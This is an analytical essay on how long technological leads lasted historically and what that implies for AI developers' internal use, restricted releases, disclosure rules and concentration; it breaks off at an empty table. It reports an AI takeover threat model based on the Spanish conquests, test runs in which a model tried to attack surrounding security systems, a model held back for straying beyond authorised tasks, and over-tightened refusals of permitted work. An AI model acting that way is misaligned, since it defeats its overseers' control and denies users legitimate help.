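The F-117, the first combat aircraft designed mainly to avoid radar, first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983. Its flat panels reflected radar waves away from the receiver. Lockheed engineers calculated its shape using equations that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in 1962. The Soviet Union made much less use of his theory than the United States did.

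The F-117 stealth aircraft was only partly secret. The Pentagon had said in 1980 that it was working on stealth aircraft, and in 1986 a toy company sold a model of the rumoured plane, with the wrong name and shape. In November 1988 the Pentagon admitted that the F-117 existed and released one blurred photograph. The plane had not yet flown in combat. It was much more valuable after the secret was out, when it bombed heavily defended targets in Baghdad in 1991 without a loss. Government auditors later found that its bombs had hit less often than the Air Force claimed. In 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot one down with a system designed in the 1960s.

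No rival of the United States had a stealth combat aircraft in service until China introduced the J-20 in 2017. The American lead depended more on decades of practice with materials, testing and production than on secrecy. Rivals learned little about how to manufacture an F-117 from photographs or even wreckage. A rival can learn more from using an AI model, because it can train its own model on the answers. Manufacturing advanced AI chips takes similar practice, but most AI developers buy their chips instead of making them.

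### A company that governed a country

The East India Company, chartered by Elizabeth I in 1600, traded for a century and a half before it became a major power in India. In 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, defeated the Bengal ruler's much larger army at Plassey after persuading its commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. In 1765 the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It raised them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps ten million, as Gautam Mukunda recounts in a Bloomberg column that compares the Company with today's AI developers. The Company's army grew to about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's.

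The East India Company had no large lead in weapons, since Indian rulers also had muskets and cannon. Mysore had better rockets, which the British copied. The Company's advantages were well-drilled infantry, support from the British navy, reliable credit and, after 1765, tax revenue. It also had political support in Britain, where Mukunda notes that nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned its shares or received payments from it.

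Parliament reduced the East India Company's independence in stages. It took some control in 1773, when the Company needed a loan to avoid bankruptcy, and ended the Company's monopoly on British trade with India in 1813. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied, and their revolt became a widespread uprising. Britain then took over the Company's territory and army.

Mukunda worries that AI companies could also turn wealth into political power, noting that AI billionaires spent over $29 million on a single congressional primary in New York. But different companies backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda replies that spending on this scale can frighten politicians even when it fails to win. It is more worrying that the East India Company depended on Indian soldiers and lost the country when enough of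 them refused to obey, because a company with autonomous weapons would not face that kind of mutiny. Such a company would still need a government that tolerated it or was too weak to stop it, and Parliament was always strong enough to stop the East India Company.

### Industrial leads

Britain used laws to try to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad. It banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but this did not work for long. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. About 12 years later, a German merchant used smuggled knowledge of the machines to build a mill near Düsseldorf, also called Cromford. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, emigrated to the United States and rebuilt the machinery there largely from memory.

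Britain remained the most industrialised country per person for roughly a century. Rivals who obtained one of its machines still needed coal, canals, engineers, customers and capital. Britain used its lead to become the centre of world trade and finance, and to win wars against states with older weapons, such as China in 1842. The United States overtook Britain as the largest manufacturer by about 1890, because it had a much larger population and more resources. Germany caught up partly by training more scientists and engineers. AI developers also have advantages that a rival wouldn't gain by copying their models, such as customers and data centres. But a rival AI developer mostly has to buy the same chips, whereas Britain's rivals had to build an industrial society.

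John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, founded in 1870, controlled about 90% of American oil refining within a decade. Its refineries were large and efficient, and it used its size to get secret discounts from railways. It bought rival companies and kept some running under their old names, so that customers thought they were still independent. Newspapers, lawsuits and official inquiries gradually revealed these practices, and the journalist Ida Tarbell brought much of the evidence together in a series of articles beginning in 1902.

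By the time the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the company's market share had already fallen to about two-thirds, partly because new oil fields in Texas had helped competitors grow. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept shares in all 34 successor companies and became richer than before. An AI company that lost its technical lead could similarly leave its owners with enough money to influence politics for decades. Standard Oil's market power is a looser comparison, because an AI developer can sell the same model to everyone, while a refinery can sell each barrel only once.

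### Who owned the railways after the crashes

Britain's railways are a reason not to assume that the pioneer of a technology will end up in control of it. Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1847. The boom collapsed, and mergers then produced a few large regional monopolies, as *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026) recounts. Parliament tried to control their prices and make them share their tracks, but the companies resisted for decades.

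American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. At the peak in the early 1870s, the country spent nearly 5% of its output on building them, according to Fortune (2026). The crash of 1873 began when the bank of Jay Cooke, one of the boom's main financiers, failed. About a quarter of American railways went bankrupt after that crash and again after 1893, according to the investment firm Alhambra Partners. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. One of them belonged to the banker J.P. Morgan, who reorganised bankrupt lines. In New England he set out to combine some 336 rail, ferry and other firms into a monopoly, according to *The Curse of Bigness*.

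The railway companies had political power throughout. A guest told the journalist Derek Thompson in an interview that the transcontinental railways created modern political lobbying and largely bought Congress. But Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that they couldn't keep most of the wealth they made possible. A farmer in Iowa who could now sell grain in Chicago paid the railway for transport and kept the rest of the gain. Regulators eventually limited what railways could charge. The companies also knew little about which farms were most profitable, and lacked both the skills and the legal freedom to take over farming.

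Kshirsagar thinks AI could turn out differently. No regulator caps what AI companies charge. The companies that own the data centres can see which customers' products are growing quickly, and they already sell competing software. Railway tracks remained useful for decades after a financial crash, as did fibre-optic cables after the crash of the early 2000s. But Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years, so a new company couldn't build a lasting business on cheap equipment from a bankrupt one. That may be too pessimistic, since the big cloud companies have been writing off their servers over about five or six years. Open-weight models could also remain free to use after a crash.

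Mint reported in *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) that the Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week in November 2026. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If that happened, having cash during the crash could matter more than having had the best model.

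### The Spanish conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, has used the Spanish conquests in the Americas as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. He took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in an ambush in 1532, although Atahualpa had an army of some 40,000 men nearby. Pizarro's force took the Inca capital, Cuzco, the following year.

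Kokotajlo argues that a small group can sometimes conquer a far larger society even with only somewhat better technology, strategy and diplomacy. On this view, an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined could still win by finding allies, breaking promises at the right time and playing its enemies against each other. The same could be true of a small group of people with AI advisers.

Historians attribute much of Spain's success against the Aztec and Inca empires to Indigenous allies and disease. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists Spanish boldness, guns and horses among the causes, along with divisions inside both empires. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, above all from Tlaxcala, fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan and greatly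 weakened its army. The Inca emperor may also have died in an epidemic, probably of smallpox, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo answers that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured major ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from disease. He also argues that even if an epidemic had weakened an empire by 90%, the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered. One critic replied that a society can lose far more than 90% of its power when it loses 90% of its people, because nobody is left to organise a defence. The criticism seems right for places where whole chains of command had died. But it doesn't explain the success of Albuquerque, who mostly took ports and forts and didn't try to rule large populations.

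Like Cortés, a small group with AI could seek allies among people who hate the existing rulers. But the Tlaxcalans couldn't know what Spain would become, whereas potential allies of an AI company have read the warnings. They might also learn from what happened to Cortés and his allies. Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had helped him, and the Spanish crown then reduced his power because he had become too rich and popular, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*.

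### Comparing how long the leads lasted

The dates in the table are approximate, and some depend on what counts as an equivalent. The years of secrecy start from the first working version, except for the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography, where they start from the beginning of the project.

| Lead | Years secret | Years exclusive | Gain | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra (Britain and its allies) | 34 (1940–1974) | About 4 (1941–1945) | Fewer ships lost and probably a shorter war | Germany's defeat |
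| Public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | 27 (1970–1997) | 6 (1970–1976) | Very little | Independent discovery |
| Atomic bomb (United States) | 3 (1942–1945) | 4 (1945–1949) | A part in Japan's surrender, then limited bargaining power | Soviet test, helped by spies |
| F-117 (United States) | 7 (1981–1988) | About 34 for stealth combat aircraft (1983–2017) | Attacks on well-defended targets with few losses | China's J-20 |
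| East India Company | None | About 200 as a trading monopoly, 93 as tax collector in Bengal | Taxes and territory | Takeover by the British state |
| Industrial technology (Britain) | Machine designs only | About 12 for mechanised spinning, about 100 for industry per person | Leading role in trade, finance and naval power | Copying and larger rivals |
| Standard Oil | Some discounts and owners | About 30 as the dominant refiner | Profits and a lasting fortune | New oil fields and a court order |
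| American railway groups | None | No single holder | Control of most track by the early 1900s | Price regulation and later road transport |
| Weapons and horses (Spain in the Americas) | None | Several decades | Two empires | Rivals adopted horses, and the colonies later won independence |

Secrecy was a poor guide to whether a holder was the only one with a technology. GCHQ kept its secret for 21 years after it lost its monopoly, and the United States remained the only country with stealth combat aircraft for almost three decades after it acknowledged having them. An outsider who learned that a developer had a secret model would therefore still not know whether anyone else had an equally good one.

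The exclusive period also has to be long enough for the holder to use the technology. Bletchley needed about a year to make Ultra useful. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but for most of that time it had too few to win a war against the Soviet Union. If open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones within months, as they recently have on hacking, a developer will have only months to do what took other leaders years. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, though communication and transport were much slower then.

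### Why famous cases mislead

These nine cases are not a random sample. People remember Cortés because he succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men and weapons similar to those of Cortés, and only four of the men survived. The Mapuche in southern Chile adopted horses and kept the Spanish out for more than two centuries. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo says that after finding two successes, he looked for a third and found Albuquerque, whom he had not heard of. This is better than picking a case he already knew, but it still selects for success.

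A calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Let $p$ be the true share of leads that bring their holders great power. Suppose historians write about a successful lead with probability $s$ and an unsuccessful one with probability $f$. The share of successes among the leads we read about is:

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If only 5% of leads succeed, but historians cover every success and 5% of the failures, about 51% of the cases they cover will be successes. If they cover 20% of the failures, it will be about 21%. We don't know what share of successes or failures historians cover, so we can't infer the true success rate from their cases. Adding more famous cases would not help. A researcher would need a list of leads drawn up without knowing how they ended, such as all major weapons first introduced by one country in a given century.

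The table is also biased because it can't include leads that nobody ever disclosed. A historian who compiled it in 1970 would have left out Ultra and public-key cryptography, and would probably have credited some Allied victories to good generalship. The average duration of known secrets could therefore understate how long secrets last. If a very useful lead stayed perfectly hidden, history would also look as if secret leads rarely mattered.

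The cases are better evidence about mechanisms. Each shows that something can happen, such as a company governing millions of people, and roughly how long it took. They also show ways a lead can fail that a scenario writer might overlook. GCHQ had no use for its invention, and Truman had no threat suited to a road blockade. But one example of a mechanism is very weak evidence of how often it works, and even weaker evidence of how often it would work with AI.

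### How cheaply AI is copied

AI differs most from the older technologies in how easily someone can copy the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about four and a half hours. A thief with a copied model and enough suitable computers could be running it the next day, whereas Slater had to rebuild his machines from memory and Soviet engineers with stolen drawings needed four more years to test a bomb.

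Easy copying also helps the leader. The Air Force received 59 operational F-117s over about eight years, and Bletchley had to recruit and train thousands of people. A developer with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a new model on the day it finishes training. So AI could shorten both the time a lead lasts and the time its holder needs to exploit it, and past durations are a poor guide to which would shrink more.

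The computers themselves are much harder to copy. They need buildings, electricity, and chips from a few very complex factories, so they are more like stealth aircraft than a cryptographic idea. If a developer lost its model to rivals but still had most of the computing power, it could run more copies than they could and train the next model sooner. Its advantage would then be more like Britain's in the 19th century, when other countries had the machines but not yet the industry.

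## AI used by developers and chosen customers before general release

AI developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also gives the date staff began using the model widely. For most other models, outsiders have to piece this date together from launch posts and news reports.

### Who got each model, and when

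In the table, "by" and "before" mark the latest date on which internal use or testing could have begun. It may have started much earlier.

| Model | First known internal use | Restricted release | General release | Who had access in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | February 2023, inside Microsoft's Bing | 14 March 2023 for ChatGPT subscribers | OpenAI, outside testers, Microsoft and a few business customers |
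| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None by late June 2026 | Anthropic, outside testers and partners that maintain important software |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | Unclear | 9 June 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic, others unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | About a week after launch | OpenAI and organisations in its Daybreak security programme |
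| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | By August 2026 | September 2026 | None planned at launch | A small group of testers, then approved defenders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 (tests) | None | None | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Before 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | None at the announcement | Google and users it chose |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | None known | None by 6 October 2026 | OpenAI |
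| GPT-6 Cyber | Before 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | None at launch | OpenAI and vetted security customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before 17 November 2026 | None known | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI and outside testers |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it to the public about seven months later, after safety tests and further training. Microsoft ran a version in its Bing search engine from February 2023 without naming the model, and companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley built products on it before the public release. GPT-4 could do little AI research by itself, so OpenAI probably gained much less from those months than it would from the same head start with a 2026 model.

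Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic was worried about the model's abilities, so it held a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems before making it widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April, Anthropic offered it to partners that maintain important software, for cyber defence only. The company said its safety policy had not required this restriction, so it had chosen both to limit access and who would get it.

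Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from around the end of June, reports that the US government used export controls to delay Fable's deployment and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So governments, as well as developers, can affect how long the public waits for a model.

OpenAI has not said when it first used GPT-6 Astra internally. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. This is the top level on its risk scale, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra went first to Daybreak organisations on 3 September, with paying users to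 follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers, described the model as generally available and said that staff had been using it for "weeks before launch".

By November 2026, the public's wait for OpenAI's general abilities had become fairly short, but its access to the company's hacking abilities was shrinking. OpenAI had reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to approved defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 5 November it released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers in a stricter tier, Daybreak Red, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. Ordinary subscribers got GPT-6.2 Astra on the day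 it came out, 17 November, but OpenAI had tightened its refusals so much that it was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company held back the earlier model in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised tasks. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

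A developer can also show the public what a model can do without letting anyone use it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a similar case from the year before, in which an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but the company did not plan to release it for months. In both cases, rivals knew that the ability existed, which may have helped them decide what to work on, but they couldn't use it.

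### Measuring the gap

Measuring a release gap involves some judgement about when it starts and ends. Staff who train a model try unfinished versions long before most of their colleagues do. The start date that matters most for power is probably when a large part of the company begins working with the model. Anthropic published that date for Mythos Preview. For GPT-4, only the end of training is known, so the seven-month gap may overstate how long staff could use it for everyday work.

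When the gap ended depends on which model counts as equally able. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 while Mythos Preview was still its most capable model, so Opus 4.8 did not close the gap. Fable 5 could have closed it on 9 June at the earliest, 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview. If only Fable 5's successor closed it, which Anthropic released on 1 September, the gap lasted 189 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April, could also have closed it, after about two months, because it matched the early Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks, but a newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better on that network.

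The gap between early access and general release can also differ among a single model's capabilities. Astra's general abilities reached paying users within weeks, but its advanced cyber functions remained limited to approved customers. A single figure for the whole model would obscure the gap for cyber functions, which matters most to someone worried about hacking.

### From months to ability

A gap in months says little about power unless we know how fast models are improving. METR measures this by the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every $d$ months, a gap of $g$ months is worth a factor of:

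$$2^{g/d}$$

Delaney and Acharya cited METR's estimate from 2025 that task length doubled roughly every seven months. More recent estimates, including Anthropic's, are nearer four.

| Release gap | Ratio of task lengths if they double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |

With a two-month gap and the faster rate, staff could give AI 14-hour tasks while the public's best model could manage only 10-hour ones, a ratio of 1.4. For Mythos, the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 2.9, depending on the doubling time and whether the gap is estimated at 105 or 189 days. It could be as low as 1.2 if GPT-5.5 counts as Mythos's equal.

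The formula assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in jumps. Suppose a developer starts using a new model every six months and releases each one two months later. If task length doubles every four months, each model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the last. Staff have that advantage over the public for two months out of every six and no advantage the rest of the time. The figure of 1.4 is an average over the six months, but anyone planning to exploit the lead would act during the two months when it was 2.8.

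These ratios are rough for other reasons too. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that level. The tasks come mostly from software, so the ratio could be quite different for persuasion or military planning. The usefulness of a longer task length also depends on which tasks it makes possible. Moving from 10 to 14 hours adds little if nearly everything a company needs takes under 10, but it could add a great deal if one very valuable task takes 12.

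The formula also leaves out the looser safeguards and extra computing power that a developer's staff may have. Staff would keep those advantages after general release, when the measured gap is zero.

### What developers report gaining

OpenAI has published a few examples of how its staff used Astra before its public release. They used it to turn three hours of multi-camera footage into a promotional video that got over 550,000 views in four days. Engineers also used it to find a memory problem that slowed down coding sessions in a test environment. Fixing the problem cut the delay 25-fold but increased peak memory use by about 30%. OpenAI chose these examples for an advertisement, so they are poor evidence of typical use, but they suggest that early use helps with ordinary business as well as research.

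OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that using Astra internally also shaped the monitoring system the company then applied to customers. Early access therefore has some benefits for the public, though only the developer can say how large they were.

Figures on AI research are more direct evidence of whether a developer's lead could grow. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

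These two findings fit together better than they might seem to. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work in no time at all, while the rest took as long as before. The whole would then take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

To double the speed in this way, Claude would have to take over half the work. The calculation is crude because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, and a task that makes up 1% of the work could hold up everything else. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a reassuring finding from September may not stay true for long.

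In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold in its safety policy for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI doing the research. It was less confident that the model fell below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had reached the top scores on many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic relied on noisy trends and staff reports of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and outsiders cannot repeat either kind of check.

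OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement. The system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls it the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed externally, which doesn't rule out an earlier internal one. The tests included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, writing faster programs for an OpenAI chip and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. Mowshowitz thought the improvement in training time was huge, but that the tests alone were too few to assess this capability well.

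Restricted release can also bring in money. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. A company that must defend itself against hackers who have the latest tools will pay well for the strongest ones. OpenAI therefore profits from the customers it selects for safety reasons. This gives it a financial reason to build a model and restrict access rather than not build it, even if the safety reasons are sound.

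Developers also gain knowledge by using their models early. Before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays TechCrunch's report that the search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI reported the flaws so that others could fix them, but for a while it, a private company, had hundreds of ways into software that runs many of the world's servers, and the public depended on it not to misuse them.

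### The case for holding a model back

The case for restricted release is clearest for hacking. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card, attackers would have gained access to unknown flaws in essentially all important software at once. Because fixing a flaw takes longer than starting to exploit it, giving defenders the model first lets them fix many flaws before criminals have the same tool. Delaney and Acharya call this period of early access an "adaptation buffer".

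A delay also gives the developer time to improve the model's behaviour. OpenAI put off parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests from users trying to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two later GPT-6.2 models at first resisted such tricks less well than Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust what they would refuse. OpenAI also gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

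Critics of access restrictions have sometimes adopted them once they had a similar model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos Preview. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber to approved defenders. Altman may have changed his mind after seeing what the model could do. Either way, two rivals adopted much the same policy, so the danger they saw was probably more than an excuse to favour certain customers.

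### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that developers shouldn't delay general release unless they also slow down development and internal use. A model used inside the company helps build its successor. If the model has bad aims, or serves only a few people, it can pass these traits on before anyone tests the successor for release. The greatest danger would then come during internal use, and delaying the release would only widen the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else knows about.

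The post gives several reasons to keep that difference small. General release puts strong AI in many hands, which makes it harder for a few people to dominate the rest. It also lets independent researchers study the model and lets voters and officials see what is coming. The post argues that release only to selected partners would miss most of these benefits. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe.

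That conclusion sets a high threshold for harm. Attacks on hospitals and banks could do a great deal of damage without causing a global catastrophe, and a few months' warning could prevent some of them. The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also says that attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that a model that refuses dangerous biology questions hinders defenders much less than one that refuses dangerous hacking questions.

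Delaying general release can also hurt defenders, and it protects people only to the extent that the right defenders get early access. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A large bank can probably get approval for the strongest tools, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not know how to apply.

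It also assumes that nobody else gets the model during the delay. Delaney and Acharya point out that a foreign rival who wants to reach the frontier has to steal models while they are still internal. They cite a case from July 2025 in which a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. If spies obtained an unreleased model, a longer delay would leave most people defending themselves with weaker tools than their attackers had.

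After general release, rivals can use a model for their own research or train their own models on its answers, a drawback that *Beware delaying public deployment* takes more seriously than misuse. This would spread power among more developers but also speed up the race between them. The post notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. Such a block would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. But if a developer's lead compounds through AI research, the block would also keep rivals from using the model for the work that could make one developer much more powerful than the others, even though everyone could still chat with it.

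A developer can delay a release without widening the gap between insiders and the public if it delays internal use by the same amount. OpenAI partly did this with Astra. It paused certain training for two weeks, required the model to pass an alignment test before internal use, and gave it to a restricted group of staff before others could use it as a coding agent. It also stopped internal work that didn't meet the new rules. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took a day, after which staff had the model for six weeks before any partner did and for at least three and a half months before Anthropic gave the public an equally capable model. If the aim is to prevent misuse without giving insiders a large lead, OpenAI's handling of Astra looks better, because it released most of the model quickly and withheld only the part that posed a specific danger.

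Developers can abandon their own commitments to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Delaney and Acharya expect the pressure to keep models in-house to grow, because a company whose AI speeds up research has little reason to sell it to competitors. So far, developers have still released most of their best models within months, because they need the revenue and a secret model earns none directly.

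### What developers must disclose about internal use

In January 2025, METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to disclose how they manage the risks. It also called for stronger whistleblower protection. Anthropic and OpenAI now run some tests before widespread internal use. Laws have begun to cover internal use, but mostly by requiring developers to send information to regulators.

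| Rule | When it applies | What it requires that bears on internal use | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regular summaries of the developer's assessments of these | The public sees the plan, and a state emergency agency sees the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Broadly similar duties | The public and a state office |
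| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Notice that a model has passed a threshold of training compute, and risk assessment for models on the EU market | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a report on a new model's risks and any outside testing before or when they offer the model to outsiders. *Beware delaying public deployment* criticises this requirement for slowing release without affecting internal use. It doesn't mention that the law also requires developers to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Journalists can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

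The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, $10^{25}$ operations, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will. Officials can therefore learn of a model before its launch. But most of the Act's duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the European market, and its preamble exempts purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that used a model only for its own research in California could well fall outside most of the Act until it offered the model in Europe.

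All three sets of rules were written mainly to prevent disasters, which limits what they reveal about power. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and by one of a few listed routes, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company that used an unreleased model to outcompete its customers, or to plan a very effective lobbying campaign, would have nothing to report under that definition. It also would not have to state how far the model was ahead of public ones.

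Outsiders may also learn about internal use late. If a developer adopts a model the day after sending a quarterly summary, the regulator may not read about it for three months. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it would have grown to about 1.7 times its earlier level by then. Developers must report serious safety incidents much faster, but that requirement doesn't cover an internal lead gained from a model that works as intended.

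Governments sometimes learn more through informal contact. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require more information about internal models and to test them earlier. Both measures would help officials notice if a company gained a dangerous lead, but they would do little to protect the public if the officials were among the chosen customers.

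Outsiders still can't see which staff have versions without safeguards, how many copies are running or what work those copies do. This information would show whether a company was using its best model for a few experiments or running it on most of its computers. Employees know these details, and SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An employee whose only concern was that the chief executive was gaining too much power would have a weaker claim to that protection.

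## Who holds the chips, computing power, models and revenue

What a developer can do with an unreleased model depends partly on how many copies its chips can run. A few suppliers sell most of the chips and publish their accounts, so outsiders can estimate who owns chips much better than they can tell how a company's staff use them. Economists have a standard way to measure how concentrated ownership is, and it also works for models and revenue.

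### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Suppose five firms have shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%. The index is:

$$40^2 + 30^2 + 15^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 = 2{,}850$$

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.5. A merger between firms with percentage shares $a$ and $b$ adds $2ab$ to the index, so if the firms with 15% and 10% merge, the index rises by 300 to 3,150.

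The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. They also presume harm if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The merger in the example would meet the first test, but a merger of the two smallest firms would not, because it would raise the index by exactly 100.

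The agencies set these thresholds in 2023. The FTC chairman appointed by President Trump kept them because he thought merger guidelines work best when stable, as Wohlleben reports in *The Structural Presumption* (2025). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still cites the guidelines in its review of that year's third quarter. The thresholds help officials decide which mergers to challenge, and companies can try to show that their merger would be harmless. They don't apply to a company that reaches 90% of a market by growing without merging, and a score above 1,800 doesn't prove wrongdoing.

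### From chipmaking machines to applications

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for as much of the AI supply chain as the data allowed. The values are from July 2026, though some of the underlying data are from 2024 or 2025. Akimitsu found low concentration among AI models and cloud companies, and much higher concentration among their suppliers.

| Layer | Market | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized holders |
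|---|---|---|---|---|
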